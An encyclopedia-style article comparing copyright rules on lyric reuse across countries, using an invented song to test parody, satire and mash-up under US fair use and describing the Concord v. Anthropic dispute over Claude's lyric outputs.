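# Fair use, parody and AI-generated song lyrics in different countries

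## Lyrics, copyright and exceptions

Copyright lets the writer of a song lyric, or the publisher who has bought the rights, control who may copy the words, rework them or present them to the public. Critics may still quote a verse without permission, and in many countries comedians may rework one. Countries set these limits differently. The United States has fair use, an open defence that courts apply case by case. European Union law has a fixed set of exceptions, one of which covers parody and pastiche (works that openly evoke an earlier one). Britain, Canada and Australia have fair dealing, which covers only purposes named in the statute, and some countries have no parody exception at all.

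Chatbots such as ChatGPT have made these differences matter to far more people, because anyone can now request a lyric. The result may be the words of a known song, a humorous version of them, or new lyrics in the same songwriter's style. The user may live in a different country from the company that runs the chatbot, and most of the rules that apply are older than the technology.

### What copyright covers in a lyric

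British law treats a song's words and music as separate works. Section 3 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a literary work as any work, other than a dramatic or musical one, that is "written, spoken or sung", and a musical work as the music without the words. The lyric is therefore a literary work, and a chatbot that returns only text affects only the rights in the words.

Most countries' copyright rules follow the Berne Convention and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) Copyright Treaty of 1996, which supplements Berne for digital uses. Reusing a lyric can infringe four rights that these treaties give authors. The right of reproduction covers copying "in any manner or form". The right of adaptation covers arrangements and other alterations. The right of communication to the public includes putting a work where people can reach it at a place and time they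 choose, such as on a website. The moral right of integrity, which authors keep even after selling the other rights, lets them object to any distortion of the work that would harm their honour or reputation.

How these rights apply to a chatbot's reply is open to argument. In *A Comparative Framework For AI Regulatory Policy*, Mazzi and Di Lazzaro describe a case in which a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a chatbot's display of parts of protected press articles is reproduction, communication to the public, or both.

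The economic rights in a lyric do not cover the idea behind it. Both the WIPO treaty and the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, extend protection "to expressions and not to ideas". *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training* lists this distinction among the reasons national laws on AI training are converging. Anyone may write about a lonely journey home, in rhymed couplets, in the melancholy style of a particular songwriter. Copyright does not protect single words either. In *Exxon Corporation and Others v Exxon Insurance Consultants International Ltd*, an English judge refused to treat an invented company name as an original literary work because the word had no meaning and suggested nothing on its own. A stock phrase such as "kiss you goodnight" has a meaning, but no living songwriter originated it.

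The hard cases involve copying more than a stock phrase but less than a whole verse. The treaties contain no minimum word count, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that near-verbatim copies infringe too. American courts look for substantial similarity, and one of them asked whether the defendant had taken too much of "what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners". Brian McBrearty, a forensic musicologist interviewed in Music AI's *A Forensic Musicologist's Take on Why Song Lyrics are the Key*, thinks lyrics are more likely than books to infringe and to be caught, since short phrases tend to be catchy. This is a practitioner's impression on a company's website, but it fits a test based on what ordinary listeners notice.

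### The questions a court asks

A court first decides whether the defendant has copied protected expression. Stober and Dornis (2025) note in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* that legal doctrine puts this question before any exceptions. If the lyric shares only a theme or style with the original, the case ends there and the defendant doesn't need a parody defence.

If the defendant has taken expression, the court asks whether an exception excuses it, and then who is responsible. The answer is usually obvious when a person wrote the lyric, but a generated lyric has at least two candidates, the user who typed the request and the company that trained and runs the model. Finally, the court asks which country's law applies. Under the Berne Convention, it is the law of the country where the owner claims protection, which can change the answers to all the earlier questions.

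### Open standards and closed lists

Much of the disagreement between countries is about exceptions, and the treaties allow these differences. According to IFLA's *Legal Framework*, an overview from the international federation of library associations, the Berne Convention requires only two exceptions, for news and for quotation. A quotation must come from a published work, accord with fair practice, be no longer than its purpose justifies and name its source. All other exceptions, including parody, are optional.

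In a 2003 study for WIPO, the Australian scholar Sam Ricketson compared the two main ways of writing such exceptions. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act is an open standard. It lists example purposes, such as criticism and teaching, and has judges weigh any other use against four factors, including the effect on the original's market. Article 5 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive is a closed list of some twenty permitted uses, from private copying to the repair of equipment. One item reads, in full, "use for the purpose of caricature, parody or pastiche". A use that isn't on the list needs permission, even if it is harmless. Ricketson placed Australia about halfway between the two, because its judges weigh fairness but only within listed purposes.

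Stober and Dornis, writing about AI training, describe the usual trade-off between an open standard and a closed list of exceptions. An open standard can cover a use that no legislator foresaw, but its result is less predictable because it isn't known until a judge has ruled. For lyrics, the difference is smaller than it looks because the closed list doesn't define parody. European judges have had to work out what "parody" and "pastiche" mean, much as American judges have had to work out what is fair.

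### The three-step test

International treaties limit the copyright exceptions a legislature can create. The Berne Convention sets a three-step test for exceptions to the reproduction right, and TRIPS and the WIPO Copyright Treaty apply it to other rights as well. An exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the legitimate interests of the author or right holder.

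The first step requires an exception to have a clear and narrow purpose. The second protects the ordinary ways owners earn money from a work, which for a lyric would include licences to lyric websites and for printed songbooks. The third allows some harm to the owner if it is reasonable, and paying the owner can help an exception meet this step. An exception that fails any one step fails the whole test, as Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* explains. The order of the steps also matters, because a levy or licence fee cannot save an exception that fails the second, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*.

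Scholars disagree about what the three-step test rules out. In his WIPO study, Ricketson doubted that fair use passes the first step, because being fair hardly makes a use for an unspecified purpose a "certain special case". He also had doubts about the EU's parody exception, which has to satisfy the general test because Berne has no specific exception for parody. Geiger, Gervais and Senftleben (2013) were more permissive, concluding in *The Three-Step Test Revisited* that a country may let its courts identify permitted uses case by case. The record so far favours their view, since no World Trade Organization panel has condemned fair use or a parody exception. The only panel to interpret the test, in 2000, considered a different section of the American act.

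The three-step test is more restrictive in the EU. Senftleben argues that the test both allows and limits exceptions in the international treaties, but that EU legislation uses it only to limit them. A parodist there must first fit one of the exceptions listed in EU law and then satisfy the three steps.

Generative AI has revived the debate over the second step. The *Market Dilution* post argues that machine-made works can conflict with normal exploitation, even if none of them infringes individually, when readers treat them as interchangeable with human work and there are enough of them to reduce demand. This would matter for imitations of a songwriter's style, which the post considers legally irrelevant individually. But the post's argument concerns the exceptions that allow training, and *Text and Data Mining, Generative AI, and the Copyright Three-Step Test* (2026) questions whether the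 three-step test applies to copies made for data mining at all.

### How a language model produces a lyric

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts the training text well. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate rule then picks one token, and the cycle repeats. The rule may always pick the most likely token, so the same request gives the same lyric, or it may pick at random according to the probabilities, so the lyric varies from run to run.

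This procedure can produce both new lyrics and memorised ones. When a model writes a new verse about a night journey, many next words are plausible, and no single sequence is much more likely than the others. A model has memorised a verse when training has made the original's next word far more probable than any alternative at nearly every step. For simplicity, this example treats each word of a forty-word verse as one token. If the model gives the original word a probability of 0.99 every time, it reproduces the whole verse with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If it gives the original word a probability of 0.5 every time, which is still a strong preference, the probability of reproducing the verse is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

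Researchers cannot read a memorised text directly from a model's weights, so they look for it in the output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 freely downloadable models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. One exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which generated almost the entire first Harry Potter novel when given its opening words, with a 99.2% match to the original by Lemley and Cooper's account. The same method recovered nothing close to verbatim from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although that novel was also in the training data. This is only weak evidence that the model had not memorised the novel, since a different prompt might have worked.

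Researchers only partly understand why models memorise some texts and not others. Stober and Dornis report three known influences: larger models memorise two to five times more than smaller ones of the same family, models more readily reproduce passages that recur in the training data, and a longer excerpt in the prompt makes extraction much easier. The literature review in *ParaPO* (2025) also names model size and repetition.

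Repetition is the main reason to expect models to reproduce lyrics word for word. A chorus recurs within the song, and fans then copy the song across lyric sites, forums and social media. In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this sharing and rhyme as reasons to test models on lyrics, though they did not compare lyrics with prose. Lyrics are also short, so a model has fewer chances to deviate from the text. At the same probability of 0.99 per word, a model would reproduce a four-hundred-word passage intact less than 2% of the time.

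Chen and colleagues asked seven models, all since superseded, for the lyrics of popular songs in four languages. When asked in English for English songs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused every time, while Llama-3-70B never refused. The lyrics Llama-3-70B gave were often partly invented, with made-up text accounting for 27% of its output for English songs and 89% for Chinese ones. So a confident answer may contain little of the real song. A refusal is weak evidence about what a model has memorised, because companies add filters that can block memorised text. A German court and an English court have reached different conclusions on whether text memorised in a model's weights is legally a copy.

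### Six lyrics from one song

An invented song makes it possible to compare countries on the same facts. "Last Tram Home" is the work of an imaginary living songwriter, Ada Marlow. It is in copyright, and fans have posted it all over the internet. It has four lines:

> The last tram home is a lantern full of rain,  
> I keep your seat warm till you ride with me again;  
> The driver hums your name at every stop we pass,  
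> And I kiss you goodnight on the fogged-up glass.

Six users each ask a chatbot for a lyric and post the result on a public web page. None of them has Marlow's permission.

In the first, which is the copy, the user asks for the words of "Last Tram Home" and the model returns all four lines unchanged. The user did not supply the words and the model did not search the web, so it must have memorised them.

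The parody makes fun of the song's own sentimentality:

> The last tram home is a lantern full of rain,  
> I've kept your seat since April and they've fined me for it again;  
> The driver begs for mercy at every stop we pass,  
> And I've caught a filthy cold from kissing the glass.

The satire borrows about as much. It too keeps the opening line, the words "at every stop we pass" and all four rhymes, but its target is a transport minister and it has no quarrel with Marlow:

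> The last tram home is a lantern full of rain;  
> The minister has cut it and he'll cut the rest again;  
> He counts up what he's saving at every stop we pass,  
> And he wishes us goodnight through his limousine glass.

The tribute contains no joke. A fan asks for a lyric that answers the song and posts it with a dedication to Marlow, whose lines any admirer would recognise:

> Your last tram home, that lantern full of rain,  
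> Still stops beneath my window, and I ride it again;  
> I learned the town by heart from every stop you pass,  
> And I write my thanks to you on the fogged-up glass.

For the mash-up, the model alternates Marlow's first and third lines with two from another invented song, "Ninety Stairs", by a different writer. It changes nothing and adds no comment on either song:

> The last tram home is a lantern full of rain,  
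> Ninety stairs and the lift is out again;  
> The driver hums your name at every stop we pass,  
> And a light's left on behind the landing glass.

The sixth user asks for a new song in the manner of Ada Marlow and gets the style lyric, which begins:

> A thimble full of thunder at the all-night laundrette,  
> I fold the shirt you left here and it isn't dry yet.

The lyrics use her couplets, her theme of an absent lover and her habit of putting weather inside small objects, but none of the lines comes from "Last Tram Home" or anything else she has written.

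## Fair use and parody in the United States

American copyright law has no separate exception for parody, so parodists have to rely on fair use. Judges have worked out how it applies to parody case by case. Fair use is the most litigated limit on copyright in the United States, according to CALI's casebook chapter on the subject, *Chapter 12*, and several of the leading parody cases are about songs.

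### The four factors

Parody isn't among the example purposes in section 107 of the Copyright Act. The official text on GovInfo lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research, but only as illustrations. The four factors that courts must consider are:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
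3. the amount and importance of the part taken, compared with the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the work's value or potential market.

To assess the purpose and character of the use, a judge asks whether the new work merely replaces the original or is transformative, meaning that it adds something with a further purpose or a different character. The nature of the original work rarely decides a parody case. Creative works get stronger protection than factual ones, but parodists almost always copy famous creative works, so this factor counts against nearly all of them equally.

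Courts consider the importance of the material taken as well as its length. *The Nation* magazine lost a Supreme Court case in 1985 over about 300 words from President Ford's memoirs, partly because the justices considered those words the heart of the book. To assess market effect, courts consider both the sales the owner lost to the defendant and what would happen if many people did the same thing. They also consider the market for derivative works, meaning adaptations such as translations, films and new arrangements.

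Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favor each side. A highly transformative use can outweigh the fact that it made money, and a parody that copies a great deal is more likely to compete with the original. The defendant has the burden of proving fair use, so if neither side offers evidence about the market, that counts against the defendant, as it did in the leading case.

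### Campbell v. Acuff-Rose

Roy Orbison and William Dees wrote the rock ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman" in 1964 and assigned their rights to a publisher, Acuff-Rose Music. In 1989 Luther Campbell of the rap group 2 Live Crew wrote a comic version, "Pretty Woman". The group's manager offered to credit the writers and pay a fee. Acuff-Rose refused, but the group released the song anyway and credited the writers. The recording had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies by the time Acuff-Rose sued.

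2 Live Crew copied the first line of the lyrics and the opening bass riff, which they repeated. After that line, they replaced Orbison's admiring stranger with a man who taunts one woman for being hairy and another for being bald, and who is relieved to learn that a third woman's baby isn't his.

A trial judge ruled for 2 Live Crew, but the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that the song's "blatantly commercial purpose" ruled out fair use and that the group had taken the heart of the original. In 1994 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. Justice David Souter considered the fair use factors in order in his opinion, which WIPO publishes in full.

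In considering the purpose of the use, Souter asked whether "a parodic character may reasonably be perceived", and found that it could. Listeners could take the crude verses as a comment on the naivety of the original, in which a man's fantasy about a woman in the street comes true. The justices declined to judge the quality of the parody, and they did not require the group to have labelled the song as one.

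The Sixth Circuit had treated every commercial use as presumptively unfair, relying on one sentence in a 1984 Supreme Court case about home video recording. Souter replied that critics, reporters and even teachers generally work for profit, so the presumption would count against most of the purposes listed in section 107. Selling a work counts against the defendant to varying degrees. An advertiser who uses a parody to promote a product can expect less leniency than a group that sells the parody itself.

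The Court also held that taking the heart of a song is not always too much. A parody fails if nobody recognises its target, and listeners recognise a song by its most memorable part. A parodist may therefore take at least enough to "conjure up" the original. How much more is reasonable depends on how far the new song's main purpose is parody and how likely it is to replace the original in the market. 2 Live Crew copied one line of the lyrics and then departed from them, and Souter could not see how that was excessive.

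In judging a parody's effect on the market, US courts consider whether people would use it in place of the original song or of an adaptation the owner could license. A parody may also destroy demand for a song by making it look silly, as a scathing review may close a play, but copyright gives the owner no remedy for that. The owner cannot claim lost fees for licensing parodies either. Songwriters rarely license ridicule of their own work, so the law recognises no market for it.

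However, "Pretty Woman" was also a rap song, and a publisher can license a straight rap version of a ballad. Another rap group had asked for such a licence. Neither side had offered evidence on whether the parody harmed this market, and since 2 Live Crew had the burden of proof, they could not win without a trial. The Court sent this question back to the lower courts and also asked them to decide whether repeating the bass riff was excessive. The parties settled before the courts answered either question. The Supreme Court therefore never held that "Pretty Woman" was fair use, but it did approve the group's borrowing from the words, which is the part relevant to written lyrics.

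### Why satire gets less protection

Souter's reasoning depends on what the joke targets. In American copyright law, a parody comments at least in part on the work it borrows from, while a satire uses the work to mock something else, such as a politician. "Parody needs to mimic an original to make its point," Souter wrote, while satire "can stand on its own two feet" and so needs a reason for borrowing at all. Mocking Orbison's song requires using some of it, but someone who wants to mock a senator can write a new song, and may be borrowing a famous one only "to get attention" or to save effort.

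Another reason is that songwriters have an obvious motive to refuse licenses to parodists, so without fair use the public might never hear the criticism. They have less reason to refuse a satirist whose target is somebody else. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the opinion, relied on this point in his concurrence and quoted Judge Richard Posner's argument that suppressing criticism may serve the copyright owner but not society.

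The distinction between parody and satire is a matter of degree. In a footnote, Souter accepted that satire may qualify as fair use with less justification than usual when it is unlikely to replace the original, for instance because it borrows little, changes a lot or reaches few people. He also left open whether owners can claim a market for satirical versions of their work. Kennedy wanted courts to be stricter and resolve doubts against the self-proclaimed parodist, since almost any modern version of an old song can pass for a comment on its naivety. EU law, by contrast, does not require a parody to mock the work it borrows from.

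### Rewritten songs and mash-ups in the lower courts

In *Fisher v. Dees* (1986), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that closely copying a song to parody the song itself was fair use. The disc jockey Rick Dees had recorded "When Sonny Sniffs Glue", a 29-second version of the ballad "When Sunny Gets Blue", after failing to get permission. The court reasoned that a song, like a speech, is hard to parody without near-exact copying. It also distinguished criticism that suppresses demand for a song from infringement that "usurps" that demand. Souter later adopted this distinction and cited the case for the rule that a refusal of permission doesn't count against the parodist.

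In *Don Henley, et al. v. Charles S. Devore, et al* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California considered two campaign videos from Charles DeVore, a California assemblyman running for the US Senate. Each was based on a Don Henley hit. DeVore had turned "The Boys of Summer" into "The Hope of November", which mocked Barack Obama and his disappointed supporters, and "All She Wants to Do Is Dance" into "All She Wants to Do Is Tax", about Senator Barbara Boxer and climate policy. A campaign aide sang the new words over karaoke tracks. The videos kept the melodies and rhyme schemes, as well as 65% of the words of the first song and 74.7% of the second.

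Judge James Selna found that "Tax" was pure satire, with no comment on the original song or its author. "November" was harder, because DeVore argued that it also mocked Henley as a liberal celebrity. Earlier judges had disagreed about whether ridiculing an author counts as parody of the author's work. Selna saw some merit in the idea, since a musician's songs may be the only way to evoke the musician. He didn't have to decide, because even if such ridicule counted, "November" mocked Henley only slightly and copied nearly all of the original song.

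Selna ruled against DeVore without a trial. The videos were free, and several of the plaintiffs agreed that the aide's singing was no threat to Henley's. But Selna considered what would happen if such satires became widespread, and he relied on expert evidence that advertisers avoid songs already associated with a product or cause. He also treated the videos as commercial because they brought in publicity and donations without DeVore paying the usual licence fee, although earlier courts had treated campaign advertisements as non-commercial.

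Selna misread *Campbell* on one point. He wrote that the Supreme Court sent both the opening line and the riff back to the lower court, but Souter had approved the use of the line. The mistake made little difference to DeVore, who copied most of the words, but it matters to anyone who takes one famous line and changes the rest. The older cases Selna cited suggest that outcomes vary widely. One defendant won after taking two words and four notes from "I Love New York", and another after altering three lines of a song. Others lost after merely putting dirty lyrics to an existing tune.

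The Ninth Circuit ruled on a mash-up in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). ComicMix had prepared *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, an illustrated book that put the *Star Trek* crew into imitations of Dr. Seuss's drawings and verse. The trial judge considered the book highly transformative, but the appeal judges disagreed. They found that it did not comment on Dr. Seuss's work, closely reproduced many of the drawings, and competed with spin-offs that his company already licensed. They also found that all four fair use factors weighed against ComicMix. A mash-up can still be fair use, but it needs a purpose beyond combining two works.

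### What Warhol changed

The Supreme Court returned to transformative use in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and in 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let Andy Warhol base one illustration on the portrait. Warhol made 15 more works from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to Condé Nast, *Vanity Fair*'s parent company, for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. Condé Nast used the work on the cover of a commemorative issue.

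The justices considered only whether the purpose and character of that licence favoured fair use, and held by seven votes to two that it did not. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, examined the particular use Goldsmith objected to. The foundation was using the image for money and for much the same purpose as Goldsmith, who also licensed her photographs to magazines for stories about Prince. A new meaning or message was not enough on its own, because most adaptations have one. Sotomayor wrote that a commercial remix of Prince's "Purple Rain" doesn't become fair just because it sounds different, and that a musician can't justify sampling another artist's song just by finding it helpful.

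Some lawyers think the decision narrowed fair use sharply. Souter had described a transformative work as one that alters the original with "new expression, meaning, or message", and Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the majority had left this test "in shambles". She pointed out that the Court in 1994 had not asked whether Orbison and 2 Live Crew were both selling a catchy song about women. *The Supreme Court Narrowly Interprets Fair Use in Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, concludes that new meaning would not have been enough for this use without a "critical bearing" on the photograph. *U.S. Supreme Court Vindicates Photographer But Destabilizes Fair Use* (2023), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts enormous consequences for a framework that had been stable for nearly 30 years.

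Others see a return to *Campbell*. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting the Warhol foundation, welcomed the majority's reaffirmation of the 1994 case. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the ruling confirms the distinction between parody and satire. Sotomayor argued that new meaning had never been the whole test. If it had been, the Court in 1994 could have stopped at the rap's new words and sound, but it also asked whether the rap commented on the original.

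Parodists are in much the same position on either reading, because Sotomayor used parody as her model of justified copying. The readings differ on works that add something new without commenting on the source. The writer of such a lyric could once argue that a new message was enough, but that argument is now much weaker, at least where the lyric serves the same purpose as the song and makes money.

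However, Sotomayor wrote for the majority that targeting the original "is not always required", and she expressed no opinion on whether Warhol's creation or display of the portraits was fair. The outcome now depends heavily on how a court describes the use. Wang (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI training in *Play It Again, HAL*, arguing that the defence is stronger if a court sees a music generator as a tool for musicians rather than as entertainment.

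### The dispute over the parody line

Long before *Warhol* made the distinction between parody and satire more important, critics complained that nobody could say where the line falls. Souter conceded that parody "often shades into satire" when an artist mocks society through its songs. "Pretty Woman" could be a comment on Orbison's ballad, on romantic pop in general or on street life. As Kennedy feared, a lawyer can often find a comment on the original after the fact.

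Jokes about authors make parody even harder to define. In 2009, a federal court in New York refused to count mockery of J. D. Salinger as parody of *The Catcher in the Rye*. That same year, it accepted a joke about Walt Disney's supposed antisemitism in support of a parody of "When You Wish Upon a Star", a song Disney did not write.

Critics also think the distinction between parody and satire gives too little protection to the most valuable speech. EFF objected that DeVore's videos were core political speech, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than any other kind. Techdirt's *Copyright And The First Amendment* gives the example of a satirist who portrays former President Bush as Mickey Mouse, whom Disney could stop because the joke is about Bush rather than the mouse. Kagan made a similar point in *Warhol*. She could not see why a work about Goldsmith's photograph would deserve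 more protection than one about Prince and celebrity.

Defenders of the distinction between parody and satire reply that it concerns the reason for copying, not the value of the message. DeVore could have attacked Boxer in a song of his own, so the ruling stopped him from using Henley's music but not from expressing his opinions. Sotomayor answered Kagan in much the same way, arguing that a defendant needs a better reason for taking someone's work than "I can make it better."

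In mixed cases, courts consider what an audience could reasonably perceive and what the defendant said at the time, and they compare the amount of parody with the amount of copying. Souter suggested that even when a parody goes beyond fair use, a judge need not automatically ban it and may find that damages are enough.

The defenders explain well why the target matters, but the results are still hard to predict, because satirists sometimes win. In *Blanch v. Koons* (2006), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for the artist Jeff Koons, who had put legs from a fashion photograph into a painting, even though the painting was mostly satire. Koons had changed the image heavily and taken its least creative parts, and the photographer admitted that the painting did not harm her market. A satirist who rewrites a song will find this precedent hard to use, because the lines an audience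 recognises are usually the creative ones.

### The six lyrics under American law

Suppose a person wrote each of the six lyrics and posted it on a web page for free. This leaves aside whether fair use needs a human author. Posting for free helps the defence a little, but DeVore's fair use defence failed even though his videos were also free.

The copy is not fair use, because it adds nothing to "Last Tram Home" and anyone who reads it has no need to visit a licensed lyric site. A critic could quote some of the same lines to discuss them, but the person who posted the copy added no commentary.

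The parody has by far the best claim to fair use of the five lyrics that borrow Marlow's words. It turns each of her romantic gestures into a nuisance: the saved seat leads to a fine, the humming driver begs for mercy and the kiss on the window causes a cold. Readers can easily see this as a comment on the song's sentimentality. The writer keeps the opening line and several later phrases, but a song is hard to parody without close copying, and this one is only four lines long. Marlow is unlikely to license the parody, and nobody who wants her song would accept it as a replacement. A court would very probably find fair use.

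The satire would probably lose, although it borrows no more than the parody does. Its target is the transport minister, whom the writer could have mocked without using Marlow's song. After *Warhol*, a writer needs a better reason for borrowing than that a song about a last tram suits a joke about cutting trams. The case is still closer than DeVore's, because the satirist uses less than half of Marlow's words and none of her music, and isn't raising money. If few people read the page and the lyric is no substitute for the song or a licensed version, the satire might qualify as fair use under Souter's footnote on satire.

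Readers of *Warhol* disagree about cases like the tribute. The fan adds a new message, gratitude, which might have been enough on a generous reading of *Campbell*. After *Warhol*, a court would ask why the fan needed Marlow's words to express it. The fan could answer that the lyric comments on the song by describing what it has meant to one listener, and that comment doesn't have to be hostile. But a songwriter might well license such a reply, and the fan takes Marlow's central image without criticising it. The defence would probably fail, and the dedication wouldn't help, because crediting an author doesn't remove the need for permission.

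The mash-up has an even weaker fair use defense. It uses half of Marlow's song, and the writer adds no words. After *ComicMix*, putting two works side by side without commenting on either is unlikely to count as transformative. The author of "Ninety Stairs" could also sue.

The writer of the style lyric needs no defence, because the lyric takes none of Marlow's expression. The writer could even have made fun of her general style, since Kennedy's rule that a parody must target a particular composition, and not just a style, applies only to people who have copied something. One person's original lyric doesn't infringe her copyright, though her publisher might complain of market dilution, the loss of demand that large numbers of imitations could cause.

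## AI-generated lyrics before the US courts

By early December 2026, no American court had decided whether a lyric from a chatbot can be fair use. The case most likely to resolve the question is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which three music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic over its chatbot, Claude. They object to the model's training and to the lyrics it gives users.

### Concord v. Anthropic so far

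Universal Music Group (UMG), Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over songs by artists such as Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys. The suit covers 499 works. According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026), Anthropic does not deny that its training data contained their lyrics, and it has admitted that at least one Claude model was trained on a dataset with at least 100 of them. The publishers say the company copied the lyrics from websites and large third-party collections of web text.

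The publishers first asked Judge Eumi Lee, of the federal court in San Jose, to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics until the case was over, but she refused in March 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported that she found the request too broad and saw no proof of "irreparable harm". The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026) reports that she also objected to the publishers' asking her to define a market for training licences while fair use was still unsettled. She did not decide whether the training was fair use.

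A day later, Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic shared responsibility for infringements by its users. The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for lyrics, and some of their examples came from their own investigators, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The publishers rewrote the claims, and Lee let them proceed that October, according to a later Loeb & Loeb note. But the publishers dropped the claims the night before Anthropic filed its main brief, by Anthropic's account in PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). For their infringement claim over Claude's replies, the publishers must now show that Anthropic, rather than the user, makes the copy.

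On 23 March 2026 the publishers moved for partial summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on issues where the important facts are undisputed. They want Lee to find that Anthropic infringed their rights in both training and output, and that neither was fair use. Anthropic filed its own motion on 20 April. Trade bodies for music and book publishers supported the publishers, and copyright professors, technology associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Anthropic, according to a list on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lee held hearings on 21 and 30 October and had not ruled by early December, so the arguments described below are still only each side's claims.

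### Whether training and output are one use

Two other California judges had already considered whether training AI on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training and its scanning of books it had bought were both fair use. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarises his ruling that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but warned that training would not be fair use "in many circumstances".

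The publishers say their case differs from *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because the plaintiffs in those cases did not show that the models had reproduced their books. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Alsup's statement that infringing output would have made *Bartz* "a different case". Chhabria also thought market harm would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate the books it was trained on.

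Anthropic answers that training and output are separate uses, which *Warhol* requires a court to judge separately. It says training teaches a model language, much as a person learns from reading. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), the company says it had to collect essentially all public text on the internet, and that lyrics were a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered. It adds that its purpose cannot have been to reproduce lyrics, because anyone can read them free online and Claude has safeguards against giving them out.

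The publishers use Anthropic's own records to argue that it copied lyrics so that Claude could produce lyrics. They say reviewers refining Claude's answers chose responses with accurate lyrics and rejected inaccurate ones. They also quote a statement in an internal memo from August 2023 that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". They consider Claude's other uses irrelevant. MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform' copied lyrics* (2026) quotes them as saying that nobody could argue "with a straight face" that Anthropic copied "American Pie" to teach Claude to write computer code.

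Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, swore that the company had "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically and that similar works were interchangeable for training. The publishers also use this argument against Anthropic. They reply that *Warhol* requires a reason for taking a particular work, so a company that doesn't need their lyrics has no justification for copying them. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) sets out this argument.

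Both sides rely on *Warhol*'s instruction to examine the specific use that the owner objects to. Anthropic takes that use to be training, considered separately from output, while the publishers take it to be training on these lyrics, considered separately from all other text. The publishers' reading would make it hard to justify training on any work, because no single work is essential to a dataset of billions. Under Anthropic's reading, however, a company has to justify each copy less as it copies more.

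The second and third fair use factors add little to this dispute. The second, the nature of the copyrighted work, favours the publishers because lyrics are creative works. On the third, the amount copied, the publishers say that Anthropic copied whole lyrics, and Anthropic again answers that a general-purpose model must be trained on nearly everything. Whether Anthropic copied too much depends on what the court decides the purpose of the copying was.

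### Lyrics given on request

The publishers' simplest complaint is that Claude gives users the lyrics of a song when they ask for them. Their investigators requested the lyrics of all 499 works, and the publishers claim that Claude returned verbatim or near-verbatim copies every time. A linguistics expert they hired compared the replies with the original lyrics and also found substantially verbatim overlap.

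Under the first factor, the publishers argue that an unchanged lyric has the same purpose as the original and that Anthropic, then worth $380 billion, supplies it commercially. Under the fourth, they point to an existing market in which they license lyrics to Genius, Spotify and Apple Music, and to the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply Google and others. A user who gets the words from Claude does not need to visit any of these services. The publishers add that widespread copying of this kind would destroy their ability to license lyrics.

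They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so". The remark is embarrassing for Anthropic, but his view of the law doesn't bind a judge.

Anthropic mainly responds that the person who types the request is the direct infringer. It also says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the replies in evidence, and that it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics, which it later strengthened. On market harm, it cites an expert analysis concluding that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics.

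The publishers reply that a copy delivered to a copyright owner's investigator still infringes the copyright. They say Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued, and that Claude has since reproduced lyrics from songs including "White Christmas" and "Dog Days Are Over". They also argue that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude returns.

Even if Anthropic is right about who makes the copy, or about how rarely it happens now, that would not make an unchanged lyric transformative. If Lee finds that Anthropic itself copied the lyrics in these replies, its fair use defence will be weakest for those copies.

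### Mash-ups and other unrequested copies

According to Music Business Worldwide, other users asked for translations, guitar chords, web articles, homework help or new songs on a given topic, rather than the words of an existing song. The publishers cite Anthropic's records as evidence that Claude included their lyrics in answers to such requests. Some replies combined existing lyrics with each other or with new text, which the publishers call "mashups and mangled copies".

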